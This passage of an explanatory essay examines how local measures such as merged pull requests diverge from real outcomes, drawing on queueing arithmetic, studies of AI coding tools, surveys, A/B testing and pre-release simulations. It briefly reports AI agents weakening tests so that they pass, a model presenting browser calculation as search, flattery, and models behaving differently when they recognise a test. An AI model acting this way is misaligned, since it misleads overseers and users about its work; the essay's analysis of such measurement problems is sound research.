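3. Putting the second equation into the first gives W = (λW + 1)/μ, which rearranges to W = 1/(μ − λ).

With μ = 10, the results are as follows, assuming that reviewers accept every change.

| Changes submitted per day, λ | Changes merged per day | Average time to the end of review |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | Half a day |
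| 9 | 9 | 1 day |
| 9.5 | 9.5 | 2 days |
| 9.9 | 9.9 | 10 days |
| 12 | 10 | Grows without limit |

Going from 8 changes a day to 9.5 raises output by 19 per cent and makes each change take four times as long. Once submissions reach 10 a day, the backlog grows without limit. At 12 a day, it grows by 2 changes every day, so after 50 working days about 100 changes are waiting and a new one will take about 10 days. The programmers are submitting 50 per cent more than they did at the start, but the firm is merging only 25 per cent more.

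Real reviewers work in parallel, take urgent changes first and stay late when the queue is long, so these exact figures are unlikely to match practice. But many kinds of queue have the same steep rise near full capacity.

A firm in this position can add reviewers or slow the programmers down. If it does neither, it has to accept longer waits or less checking. Suppose it lets 4 of the 12 daily changes through without review. The reviewers are back to 8 a day, and the average review again takes half a day. But if one change in ten has a serious fault, and reviewers catch 60 per cent of the serious faults in the changes they review, the number that get through rises from 0.32 a day to 0.72. A count of merged changes includes the 50 per cent rise in output but not the rise in faults, which is more than twofold.

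### An order to double output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed its engineers a goal of using AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied what happened, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The unnamed company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis. It placed no limit on developers' use of its AI coding tools, so He and colleagues regard the results as an upper bound rather than an industry average.

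Comparing the company's output before and after the email would mix the effect of AI with everything else that changed. Because developers started using the tools at different times, He and colleagues instead compared each developer's output before and after they first used AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose use of AI hadn't changed. If one developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 26 while those coworkers go from 20 to 22, the estimated effect of AI is 4 extra pull requests a month.

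Average output rose from 21.2 pull requests per active developer per month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. The company reached that level in the tenth month. Output changed little when the email went out. A developer's output rose by about 12 per cent when they began to use AI, then kept rising as they used it more.

He and colleagues' main estimate is that AI had multiplied a developer's output by 1.46 by April 2026, and that changes affecting everybody caused the rest of the doubling. They are more confident of the effect's direction than of its size. When they treated the effect as a single step at adoption, estimates ranged from 14 to 42 per cent depending on the statistical method, and results from the two methods with the strictest comparison groups were not significant at the 5 per cent level.

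The evidence suggests that developers did not meet the target by cutting their work into smaller pieces, as Goodhart's law would lead one to expect them to. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the share with 10 lines or fewer fell from 31 to 22 per cent. The number of new features and bug fixes grew faster than the total. Developers were active on about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain. These figures do not measure how useful the extra code was, and longer pull requests could partly reflect wordier code.

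Starting to use AI raised output by 44 per cent in projects created since 2022, but by only 12 per cent in older ones, where the effect could have been due to chance. The older projects more closely resemble those in METR's first trial, in which AI slowed experienced programmers down. Spending on Claude Code, the main tool, rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold.

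### Who checked the extra code

The whole company was soon producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them, so the load per reviewer doubled. The company responded by checking pull requests less thoroughly, mostly by handing review to software.

| Share of pull requests with | At first | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
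| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |

These percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests also grew, to about 310 for every 100 at the start. By a rough calculation, the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. People also reviewed more pull requests, about 211 instead of 89, but they approved most of the additional ones without writing anything.

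At first, pull requests took longer to merge. In early 2025, 90 per cent of those that received a written human review went from first draft to merge within about 63 hours. This figure rose to 114 hours at the peak of the congestion and was still about 73 in 2026. The corresponding figure for all pull requests peaked near 66 hours and then fell, because the share of merged pull requests that received a written human review dropped from a peak of about 48 per cent to 21.

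He and colleagues found no surge in faults afterwards. Reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change, usually because it broke something, made up a slightly smaller share of all pull requests than before. The researchers also checked whether developers had to repair their AI-written code soon after merging it. Within a week of such a merge, the author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same project than to open a new feature, after allowing for how busy the author was. The difference was 0.3 percentage points and could easily be chance.

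This is decent evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but reverts capture only some kinds of problems. People revert a change when they notice a fault, trace it to that change and find undoing the change easier than fixing it. A program that gets slightly slower each month may never meet those conditions. He and colleagues had no records of service failures or known bugs. They also point out that a growing total dilutes the share of reverts. Reverts per developer rose by a factor of 1.4, while all pull requests rose by a factor of 1.8.

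Review also spreads knowledge of the code, which counting reverts can't measure. If only the author has read a piece of code, and an AI wrote most of it, there may be nobody who can repair it quickly two years later.

The company's local score doubled, but the study didn't measure what customers got from the extra work, so it can't establish whether they gained less than the score suggests or ended up worse off. It does show that a company can meet its target for merged pull requests while the meaning of "merged" changes, from code that a colleague has usually read to code that, in about a third of cases, no other person has reviewed.

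### Costs that reverts don't show

*Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) shows how code can be reverted less often and still cost more. C++ is a programming language common in software that has to run fast. The researchers work at Google and studied a large technology company whose products have billions of daily users. The company's tools record which characters a person typed and which an AI generated, so the researchers could follow AI-written code from the editor through review and into use. They analysed 3.52 million changes made between April 2025 and April 2026, and looked more closely at 10.46 million lines of C++.

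| Measure for C++ changes | AI-written relative to human-written |
|---|---|
| Review comments that block the change until resolved | 1.92 times |
| All review comments | 1.39 times |
| Time to merge | 1.19 times |
| Failed builds | about 1.3 times |
| Reverts | about 0.9 times |

A build turns source code into a program that can run, so a failed build is an early warning that takes fairly little effort to get. Tran and colleagues are generous in calling the two build-failure rates "comparable" in their summary, given the figure of 1.3.

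AI-written changes may get more review partly because they are longer. The median AI-written change was 89 lines long and the median human-written one 33, and these comparisons don't adjust for length. A change nearly three times as long that gets 1.39 times as many comments may be getting less attention per line, though it is still more work for the reviewer.

The higher computing demands appeared after release. Tran and colleagues tracked functions, the small units that make up a program, and compared those written mostly by AI with those written mostly by people. Over the year, computing time grew to 1.31 times its starting level for the AI-heavy functions and 1.25 times for the human-written ones. Memory use grew to 1.36 and 1.25 times its starting level, respectively. They put the relative differences at about 5 per cent for computing time and 8 per cent for memory.

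They trace this to patterns in the code. AI-written C++ more often copied data unnecessarily, and it contained about twice as many hand-written loops where a programmer might have called one of the company's optimised libraries. For example, a function that copies a list of 10,000 names before counting them gives the right answer and passes its tests, so nobody has a reason to revert it. But if it runs a million times a day, the company pays for the computing time used by a million unnecessary copies.

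Automatic checkers raised slightly fewer warnings about correctness and safety in the AI's code than in human code (0.94 times the rate), but more about efficiency (1.23 times). The inefficiencies seem correctable. In a test on 50 functions, telling the model which ones to avoid cut efficiency warnings by 11.1 per cent compared with a plain request.

The comparison is observational, so developers may have used AI for functions that were going to grow anyway, and the data combine older and newer models over a year. It also does not compare a faster stage of work with a slower one. It is still useful here because it measured drawbacks that the previous study could not measure, and found them where reverts were, if anything, less common.

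Some problems later affect the people who caused them. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2026), an earlier paper by He and a different group of colleagues, compares open-source projects before and after they adopted Cursor, the AI code editor that METR's developers used. It reports that the projects gained speed in the short term, but their code became more complex in the long term. More complex code is harder to change because programmers have to understand it first.

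Suppose a tool saves a team 20 hours of writing a month, but each month's code is tangled enough to add 2 hours of work to every later month. The team saves 20 hours in the first month, 18 in the second and 16 in the third, so a three-month trial would show a saving of 54 hours. In the eleventh month the saving is zero, and after that the team is slower than it would have been without the tool. A team that tidied its code as it went would keep more of the benefit.

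### From code written to software released

He and colleagues could observe the review stage but not how much finished software resulted. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured several stages of development for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where many software projects store their code. They combined public activity with Microsoft's internal records of who used which AI tools.

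They distinguish three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests the next few lines as a programmer types. Interactive agents write and edit code while the programmer watches. Autonomous agents work on a task alone and return a finished proposal. The table shows the combined effect of adopting all three.

| What developers produced | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
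| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

A commit is a set of related edits that a programmer saves with a short description, and a release is a packaged version for users. Commits rose by 180 per cent, projects by 50 per cent and releases by 30 per cent.

Older tools showed the same pattern. Autocomplete alone raised lines of code by 228 per cent, commits by 36 per cent and releases by 10 per cent. Interactive agents raised lines of code by 741 per cent, pull requests by 65 per cent and releases by 20 per cent. In both cases, most of the increase in code did not carry through to releases. Together, these two gains account for roughly all of the 30 per cent increase in releases, so autonomous agents seem to have added very little at that stage.

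Demirer and colleagues couldn't assign tools at random, so they matched each adopter with a developer who had been about as active in the same calendar week one year earlier. They used the earlier year because developers who appear not to use AI today may be using it privately. Adopters and their matches had followed similar trends before adoption. To check that the method wasn't simply picking up bursts of enthusiasm, the researchers also applied it to coding tools without AI.

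Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to weak links. Software needs both code and human work, such as reviewing, combining changes and deciding what to release. If these complement each other, a lot of one can't make up for a shortage of the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero when two inputs are useful only in fixed proportions and rises as one becomes easier to replace with the other. They estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between the output of each stage and the human effort added at the next.

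A simplified version of their model, with one stage and equal weight on each input, shows how restrictive this is. Let C be the amount of code and H the amount of human work, both starting at 1. With an elasticity of 0.25, output is

(½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

If human work stays at 1, the formula gives the results in the middle column. The last column shows the results with an elasticity of 1, for comparison.

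| Amount of code | Output, elasticity 0.25 | Output, elasticity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 1.26 | 3.16 |
| Unlimited | 1.26 | Unlimited |

Doubling the code raises output by 21 per cent. Increasing it from there to an infinite amount adds only 5 more percentage points. Once the code has doubled, the firm would gain far more from a modest improvement in reviewing code than from any further improvement in writing it.

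Demirer and colleagues estimated the elasticity from the same pattern it is meant to explain. The estimate shows how strong the bottleneck would have to be to produce these figures, but it doesn't prove that scarce human work is the cause. Part of the decline could come from counting releases, since a release may contain five changes or fifty. If AI led developers to put more into each release, the count would understate what users received.

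Demirer and colleagues looked at new apps in four marketplaces. The number of new apps grew quickly in the Apple App Store and the Chrome Web Store, a little on Google Play and hardly at all on SourceForge. But people's total use of new apps in the first three months after launch didn't rise in any of the four, and a growing share of new apps had almost no users. The extra apps may be poor, or they may be good but hard to find. If they are good but hard to find, the bottleneck has moved from the software firm to the time and attention of potential users.

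This study is the best evidence in this field for an attenuated gain. It covers many developers and three kinds of tools, and the effects shrink at every step. Releases still went up, so the result isn't a reversal. The study leaves out software that companies write for their own use, and it measures quality only by ratings and downloads.

### What surveys of software teams found

DORA, a research programme at Google, surveys people who work in software about how their organisations deliver it. It measures throughput, such as how often a team releases and how long a change takes to reach users, and stability, which falls when releases fail or need urgent repairs.

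DORA's 2024 survey linked a 25 per cent increase in the use of AI to an estimated 1.5 per cent fall in throughput and a 7.2 per cent fall in stability (Alenezi, 2026, *How AI Changes DevOps Performance*). Respondents nevertheless described better documentation and faster review, and the survey also linked AI to a 3.4 per cent improvement in code quality (Farrag, 2026, *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox*). DORA's suggested explanation for the falls was that AI leads teams to release larger batches of changes. A larger release can be more likely to fail even if each change is slightly better, because it contains more changes. For example, if each change has a 2 per cent chance of breaking a release, a batch of 5 fails about 10 per cent of the time. If the risk per change falls to 1.8 per cent but the batch doubles to 10, it fails about 17 per cent of the time.

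The 2025 survey had nearly 5,000 respondents (Bhati, 2026, *Beyond Code Generation*). This time, teams that used more AI reported higher throughput but still reported lower stability. DORA said AI amplifies an organisation's existing strengths and weaknesses.

The change in throughput suggests that a bottleneck need not cancel every gain, but the surveys can't establish what caused either result. A company under pressure to release quickly might both push its staff to use AI and skip its usual tests, and the survey would then link AI to instability that the pressure had caused. The surveys also rely on respondents' judgments of their own teams, and METR's developers misjudged even their own speed. Two surveys taken a year apart also can't establish that the same teams improved.

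In the 2025 survey, AI use was associated with both faster delivery and less stable software. This pattern fits a reversal, but the survey measured AI use and the two outcomes at the same time, so it is safer to call it an association.

A smaller survey suggests that individual programmers notice this trade-off too. *The Fast and Spurious* (Afroz, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 415 people who work in software. On each of five dimensions of productivity, the typical frequent user of AI reported no real change. One respondent said that AI gets you 70 per cent of the way in a few minutes, but that reviewing makes the last 30 per cent take about as long as the whole job used to.

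### When extra code shortens delivery

DORA's two surveys gave conflicting results on throughput, and field data can rarely show why, because teams differ in so many ways at once. Alenezi built a computer simulation in which he could change one thing at a time. Its results show what would happen if its assumptions held and are not observations of any team.

In the simulation, eight programmers each start a new change as soon as they finish the last. The changes then go through review, automatic tests and release. The weaker version of the team has two reviewers, tests that catch 55 per cent of faults, and a release every 16 working hours. The stronger version has four reviewers, tests that catch 85 per cent, smaller changes, and a release every 2 hours. Alenezi assumes that AI cuts writing time by 40 per cent but makes changes longer, slower to review and more likely to contain faults.

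| | Hours from first commit to release | Planned releases per week | Releases that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker team, no AI code | 15.7 | 2.5 | 23.5% |
| Weaker team, 75% AI code | 17.4 | 2.5 | 31.4% |
| Stronger team, no AI code | 5.6 | 17.5 | 1.8% |
| Stronger team, 75% AI code | 4.9 | 19.0 | 3.2% |

The same tool shortens delivery by 13 per cent in the stronger team and lengthens it by about 10 per cent in the weaker one. The stronger team's reviewers have time to spare, so faster writing gets changes to users sooner. In the weaker team, longer changes and slower reviews add more time than the faster writing saves. When AI writes every change, the weaker team's reviewers reach full capacity, where the queue formula gives steeply rising waits, and the average wait for review goes from 2.8 hours to 72.

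In the simulation, when the weaker team's programmers write faster, users wait longer for less reliable software. A manager could easily miss this because the team's total releases rise from 3.6 a week to 5.2, an apparent gain of 44 per cent. But planned releases stay at 2.5 a week, so all the additional ones are emergency repairs.

The longer delivery time depends on programmers using the time they save to make more changes. Alenezi ran the simulation again with the number of changes held at its old level. The weaker team's delivery time then fell by 2.5 per cent, but its failure rate still rose by 6.1 percentage points, compared with 7.9 in the original simulation. A team short of reviewers might therefore do better to spend the saved time checking changes than writing more of them.

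Nobody has directly measured the values assumed for AI, so Alenezi also ran the simulation with 600 different sets of values, including some in which AI slows writing down. AI-written code shortened delivery in 57 per cent of these runs for the stronger team and in 13 per cent for the weaker one. The difference between the teams is therefore more dependable than the earlier figures of 13 and 10 per cent. The two teams also differ in more than their reviewers, and the simulated reviewers never start approving changes without comment, as the real ones in He and colleagues' study did.

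Alenezi also simulated agents that run tests, repair failed builds and help with releases. Because these agents work on the later stages, they shortened delivery times in both teams, by 22 per cent in the weaker and 8 per cent in the stronger. Combined with AI-written code, they produced the pattern in DORA's 2025 survey, higher throughput with lower stability. AI-written code alone, in a team short of reviewers, produced the pattern in the 2024 survey. Alenezi suggests that the difference may reflect firms moving from tools that only write code to tools that also help deliver it, but he can't test this with his model.

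When a test failed, an agent sometimes made it pass without repairing the fault, for example by weakening the test. This did the most harm in the stronger team, because its better tests caught more faults and so gave the agent more chances to hide them. That team delivered faster, but the faults reaching users rose from 0.026 to 0.036 per change.

### A voice bot and 45 jobs

Bottlenecks outside software work the same way. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. The bank said the bot had reduced the number of calls reaching its staff, but the Finance Sector Union, which represents bank workers, said that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering staff overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phones. In August the bank reversed the cuts and apologised. It admitted that it had not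 adequately considered all the relevant factors when it decided the jobs weren't needed.

The case shows how a firm can misjudge the capacity it needs at the next stage. A bot usually takes the simplest calls, which leaves staff with the long ones. The case doesn't show that the bot made the service worse, because calls can rise for many unrelated reasons.

Suppose staff can handle 100 calls an hour and 90 arrive. By the queue formula, a caller spends an average of 1/(100 − 90) of an hour, or 6 minutes, waiting and talking. A bot then takes 10 of the 90 calls, and the bank cuts the staff needed to handle 10 calls an hour. If all calls were alike, capacity would be 90 and arrivals 80, and the average time would still be 6 minutes. But the remaining calls are harder, so staff can handle only 84 an hour, and the average time rises to 1/(84 − 80) of an hour, or 15 minutes. If four more customers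 an hour phoned, the queue would grow without limit.

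## Ways to tie local measures to system outcomes

The obvious cure for suboptimisation, judging every part by its effect on the whole, is hard to apply because results for the whole usually arrive late and depend on many things at once. Online platforms often face this problem because they test so many of their changes, usually with A/B tests. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects the experience of experts from 15 platforms. Large platforms run between 10,000 and more than 100,000 experiments a year, each typically lasting between three days and three months. The companies most want to know whether people will still be using the service much later.

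Suppose a platform makes 10,000 changes in a year and loses 2 per cent of its users. Any of the changes could have caused the loss, as could a competitor's new product. Testing each change for a year would help to separate these causes, but programmers would have to wait a year before they could safely build on any of the changes. A local measure that gives a result within a week is useful even if it is imperfect, provided it usually moves in the same direction as the outcome.

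### Breaking the outcome into factors

A bug in an experiment on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, once gave users very poor search results. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that queries per user rose by more than 10 per cent and revenue per user by more than 30 per cent. People searched again because the first results were useless, and they clicked on more advertisements because these looked relevant by comparison. The bug therefore scored very well on the two main long-term goals that Bing's executives had set and had encouraged many projects to pursue, which were its share of all searches and its revenue per search.

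Kohavi and colleagues split the number of queries into three factors:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session.

A session is a period of searching that ends when the user has been inactive for 30 minutes.

| Factor | Desired direction | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Users per month | Up | A better service should attract more people |
| Sessions per user | Up | Satisfied users come back more often |
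| Queries per session | Down, if users still find what they want | Good results save people from searching again |

In an invented example, 1,000 users each have 10 sessions a month and make 2 queries per session, for a total of 20,000 queries. A bug that raises queries per session to 2.2 increases the total to 22,000. If 50 users later leave and the others cut back to 8 sessions a month, the total falls to 950 × 8 × 2.2 = 16,720. A short experiment would show a 10 per cent gain, but the eventual result would be a 16 per cent loss.

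In an experiment that Sigerson and colleagues cite, Bing deliberately made its search results worse. Users put more effort into rewording their queries, but they gradually lost confidence and came back less often.

Kohavi and colleagues therefore recommend sessions per user as the main measure to increase. The choice depends on understanding why people search, because the arithmetic alone doesn't show which factors should go up. Queries per session can also fall because users give up. An A/B test can't measure the effect on users per month, since the experimenters decide how many people are in each group, so Bing assumes that a better service will attract more users. Running an experiment for longer also did not make the estimated effect more precise for several of Bing's key measures.

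### Guardrails and holdout groups

A guardrail metric is a measure that must not get worse while a team improves another. Kohavi and colleagues, for example, want Bing to raise revenue without reducing sessions per user.

In a later case, Bing tested a new layout for the titles of its advertisements. Kohavi writes in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* that suspiciously high revenue triggered an automatic alert within hours. Such alerts often reveal a serious bug, but this increase was real. Revenue rose by 12 per cent, worth more than $100 million a year in the United States alone, without significant harm to the main measures of users' experience. Bing could not have distinguished this change from the bug by looking at revenue alone.

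Bing also combines revenue, sessions per user and several other measures into one weighted score, according to the book's opening chapter, *Introduction and Motivation*. Unlike a guardrail, this score allows enough extra revenue to make up for lost sessions.

Guardrails miss harms that are too small to detect, even when those harms add up. Suppose a test can detect a fall of 0.5 per cent in sessions per user, and each of 100 changes causes a fall of 0.05 per cent. Each change will probably pass, but together they reduce sessions per user by almost 5 per cent. Adding more guardrails makes false alarms more likely. If a harmless change has a 5 per cent chance of failing each of 20 independent guardrails, it has a 64 per cent chance of failing at least one. Hitch's advice to distrust a criterion that needs one constraint after another also applies to guardrails.

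A long-run holdout group can detect harm that builds up slowly. The company randomly chooses some users who will not receive a change, or a whole set of changes, and compares them with everyone else months or years later. Sigerson and colleagues describe several long experiments in which the early result pointed the wrong way:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality checks from its ranking for a random group | Most measures of activity were higher after a month | Activity was lower after two years |
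| YouTube gave "trashy" and tabloid-style videos a lower rank | Watch time was down 0.5 per cent after three weeks | Watch time was higher after three months |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell at first | Time spent was higher after a year |

The first of these is a reversal, and randomisation makes it good evidence that the change caused the decline. Activity is the outcome that matters to the company, though, and it may differ from what is good for users.

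Most experts at the workshop thought that such changes of direction were rare and that the published literature exaggerates them because they are interesting. In 95 per cent of 200 tests analysed at Netflix, the decision after two weeks agreed with the decision after two months. Two months is still short, though, compared with the two years in the Facebook case. Effects more often change in size than in direction. At Pinterest, for example, a change to notification badges raised the number of daily users by 7 per cent at first but by only 2.5 per cent later.

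Holdouts leave some people without an improvement for a year, and the results may arrive after the company has replaced the whole product. This will often happen to a developer that releases a new language model every few months.

### Predicting a late outcome from early ones

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, present a way to estimate a late effect without waiting for it:

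1. Analysts take people whose late outcome they already know and fit a formula that predicts it from several early measures.
2. In a new experiment, they use the formula to predict the late outcome of each person.
3. They compare the average prediction for people who received the change with the average for those who didn't.

Suppose a chatbot company finds that a user's chance of still subscribing after six months is

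0.30 + 0.08 × active days − 0.05 × complaints,

where both measures come from the first week. A new version raises the average number of active days from 4 to 4.5 and the average number of complaints from 1 to 1.5. The predicted share of users who stay rises from 57 to 58.5 per cent. If the company had looked only at active days, it would have expected a gain of 4 points.

The key assumption is that the early measures capture the change's entire effect on the late outcome. Once analysts know someone's early results and background, knowing whether that person received the change should not help them predict the late outcome. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out two further assumptions. The experiment must compare similar groups, and the link between early and late results must be the same in the experiment as in the old data.

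A flattering model, like the GPT-4o update of April 2025, could violate the key assumption. Its users might be more active and complain less in the first week, so the formula would predict a gain, but they might then cancel months later after following its bad advice.

Hidden differences between people can also make the formula's predictions wrong. Suppose 80 per cent of daily users stay for six months but only 40 per cent of occasional users do, mostly because daily users have more free time. The company sends reminders that turn occasional users into daily ones. The formula predicts that their chance of staying will rise by 40 percentage points, but the reminders haven't given them more free time and may even annoy some of them into leaving. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that short-term engagement can rise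 in this way while long-term retention falls, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox.

The method has worked in some tests against real long-term results. Athey and colleagues tested it on a job-training programme in California whose participants had been followed for nine years. They found that employment in the first six quarters was enough to estimate the long-term effect on employment, with a standard error 35 per cent smaller than the direct estimate's. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared the index with actual revenue over 18 months. After the first month of data, the two gave indistinguishable estimates of the effect. A targeting rule based directly on revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably beat the company's existing practice.

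However, Sigerson and colleagues cite a 21-month advertising experiment at the music service Pandora in which methods that relied on ordinary past data often gave biased estimates of the long-term effect, sometimes in the wrong direction. The workshop's experts preferred formulas learned from earlier experiments, but few platforms have run enough long experiments. The experts also found it hard to beat the simplest forecast, which is the early effect on the same measure. Staff can understand that forecast, but they lose trust in a complicated index if nobody can explain why it changed.

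### Tests made from real conversations

Developers can also make the test itself more like real use. OpenAI does this by replaying ChatGPT conversations with a model it hasn't released yet. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the procedure:

1. They take a random sample of recent conversations, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
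2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. Another model checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about a tool, and an automated audit looks for new kinds.
4. After the release, the same checks on real conversations show how accurate the forecasts were.

The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series releases between August 2025 and March 2026. It compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual "challenging prompts", which are real prompts that had caused trouble before. In 13 cases, a misbehaviour's real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of them, and the challenging prompts did so in 7, which is close to chance.

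OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the predicted rates were off by a median factor of 1.5. If the real rate were 10 in 100,000, a forecast with that error would be either 15 or about 6.7 in 100,000.

An even simpler forecast is that nothing will change. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer than this forecast in 11 of 20 categories and was no better on average. Among the 11 categories where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer in 8. Developers most need a forecast for these large changes, but nobody knows in advance which categories will have them.

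The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated software and what real users have, which engineers may be able to fix. They finalised their GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the real rates, but the method included an update made after that model's release, so the test was not entirely a forecast.

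Realistic conversations are also useful because models can often recognise a test and may behave differently when they do. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled as tests 5.4 per cent of the real ones, 5.1 per cent of the simulated ones, and at least 98.9 per cent of those from traditional tests.

The simulation needs a large store of private conversations, which outsiders don't have. With WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. OpenAI also doesn't expect the simulation to measure misbehaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

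The test is still open-loop, because the new model's reply does not affect what the user writes next. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns. But the checks count only misbehaviour, so even a perfect forecast would not measure whether users got more useful help.

### Whether a score can settle a decision

A realistic test can still omit something that a decision depends on. Mansouri and Arai (2026), in *Deployment-complete benchmarking*, offer a way to check for this. They call a benchmark complete for a decision if any two candidates with the same results call for the same decision. Let E(s) be the benchmark's evidence about candidate s and D(s) the right decision. The benchmark is complete if there is a rule φ such that

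D(s) = φ(E(s)) for every candidate s.

Suppose a firm is considering ten coding models. Four score 50 per cent on a benchmark, and the firm's maintainers would reject the code from all of them. The other six score 80 per cent, but the maintainers would accept the code from only four of those. The firm can therefore use the score to decide on the first four models, but no further calculation with it can separate the good models from the bad among the other six, because they all have the same score. For those, the firm needs a new measurement, such as a review of 20 patches from each model.

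Mansouri and Arai tested the idea on chemicals, materials and small image classifiers, but not on language models. In Tox21, a public set of toxicity data, they grouped compounds that had identical results on seven tests. In 97.9 per cent of cases, those results did not determine the result of an eighth test, but predicting the majority result in each group was wrong for only 1.19 per cent of compounds. The first figure can be high even when exceptions are rare, because one exception is enough to make a large group count as mixed.

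The remedy was to decide without the eighth test only when at least 50 earlier compounds in the same group had all agreed, and to run the test on the rest. False decisions fell to 0.027 per cent, but more than 99 per cent of the compounds needed the eighth test. In JARVIS, a collection of data on materials, predicting one property from another gave a false decision for 20.3 per cent of materials. A similar rule reduced this to 0.128 per cent but required measuring 97.5 per cent of the materials.

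Measuring nearly everything naturally removes nearly every error, but it is worthwhile only if the measurements cost less than the false decisions they prevent. In JARVIS, 97.5 measurements prevent about 20.2 false decisions, so one measurement must cost less than about a fifth of what a false decision costs. In Tox21, it must cost less than 1.2 per cent of what a false decision costs.

The choice of measurement also matters. In a smaller JARVIS experiment, one extra measurement settled 72.0 per cent of the decisions, while another that resembled the existing benchmark settled 15.1 per cent. The first unsurprisingly did better, because it was another estimate of almost the same property that the decisions depended on. A laboratory that adds a tenth coding benchmark to nine similar ones is choosing the second kind of measurement.

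*Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) recommends that teams that want to automate data engineering build tests from the files and results they rely on, run each model several times, and compare reliability, speed and types of failure as well as the pass rate. They should then require validation and human review before using the model. The benchmark is one input to the decision, alongside the team's own monitoring.

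### Releasing a change in stages

Since no test covers everything, companies often release a change to a few users first. They monitor selected measures, give the change to more people if these look good, and otherwise roll back to the old version. Bing ran a small experiment, then a larger one with about 10 per cent of its users (Bing, 2013).

A staged release limits how many people a bad change can affect and tests the real product with real users. It needs an old version that still works and someone with the authority to restore it. It also needs the right measures, which OpenAI's small-group test of the flattering GPT-4o update lacked.

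Rare faults can easily go unnoticed in a small group of users. If a fault affects 1 user in 10,000 and the first stage has 10,000 users, there is a 37 per cent chance that it will affect none of them. A rollback restores the software, but it can't undo harm already done, such as savings lost by somebody who followed bad advice.

A staged release can also fail to reveal harm to a shared resource. Suppose the firm whose reviewers can handle 10 changes a day and whose programmers submit 8 gives a new AI tool to a tenth of its programmers, who then submit 50 per cent more. Total submissions rise to 8.4 a day, and the average time to the end of review goes from 0.5 to about 0.63 days. Comparing programmers with and without the tool won't reveal the delay, because both groups share the same reviewers. If the firm then gives the tool to everyone, submissions reach 12 a day and the backlog grows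 without limit. To detect the problem before then, the firm would have to measure the whole queue before and after the first stage, or try the tool in a separate team with its own reviewers.

### Training the parts for the whole

Developers who train several models together, such as the distance model and the pedestrian detector, usually calculate how a tiny change in each of the models' internal numbers would affect the final error. They then adjust all the numbers to reduce that error.

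This method also doesn't work directly for a written instruction or a choice between two suppliers' models, because neither can change by a tiny amount. Developers can try different combinations instead, but running the whole system for each one takes a lot of computation.

Wu, Sarthi and colleagues (2025), in *Optimas*, aim to avoid most of those runs by giving each part its own learned reward. A difference reward has to be calculated from the value of the whole, while Optimas learns to predict which of a part's outputs will lead to a better final result. Each local reward should satisfy the alignment condition, so that an output it prefers leads to at least as good a final score on average. The method works as follows:

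1. For a given input, one part produces two alternative outputs. The developers run the later parts several times from each and record which output leads to the better average score.
2. They train a reward model on many such pairs. For each pair, the training minimises −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻), where r⁺ and r⁻ are the rewards for the better and worse outputs, and σ converts the difference into a probability. If the rewards are equal, this penalty is 0.69. If the better output's reward is 2 points higher, it is 0.13.
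3. They choose a part at random and change it to earn a higher local reward. For an instruction, this means trying different wordings. For a trainable model it means reinforcement learning, and for a setting it means sampling among the possible values.
4. They test the whole system on a small set of examples and keep the change only if the final score improves.
5. After a change, they collect a few new pairs and update the rewards, because an output that used to help the next part may no longer do so. They then return to step 3.

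Wu, Sarthi and colleagues tried Optimas on five systems and compared it with several other methods. All the scores below are out of 100.

| Task | Before optimisation | Best other method | Optimas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommending products | 21.2 | 21.9 | 24.2 |
| Answering medical research questions | 57.5 | 67.9 | 69.1 |
| Searching biomedical data | 40.7 | 41.4 | 50.5 |
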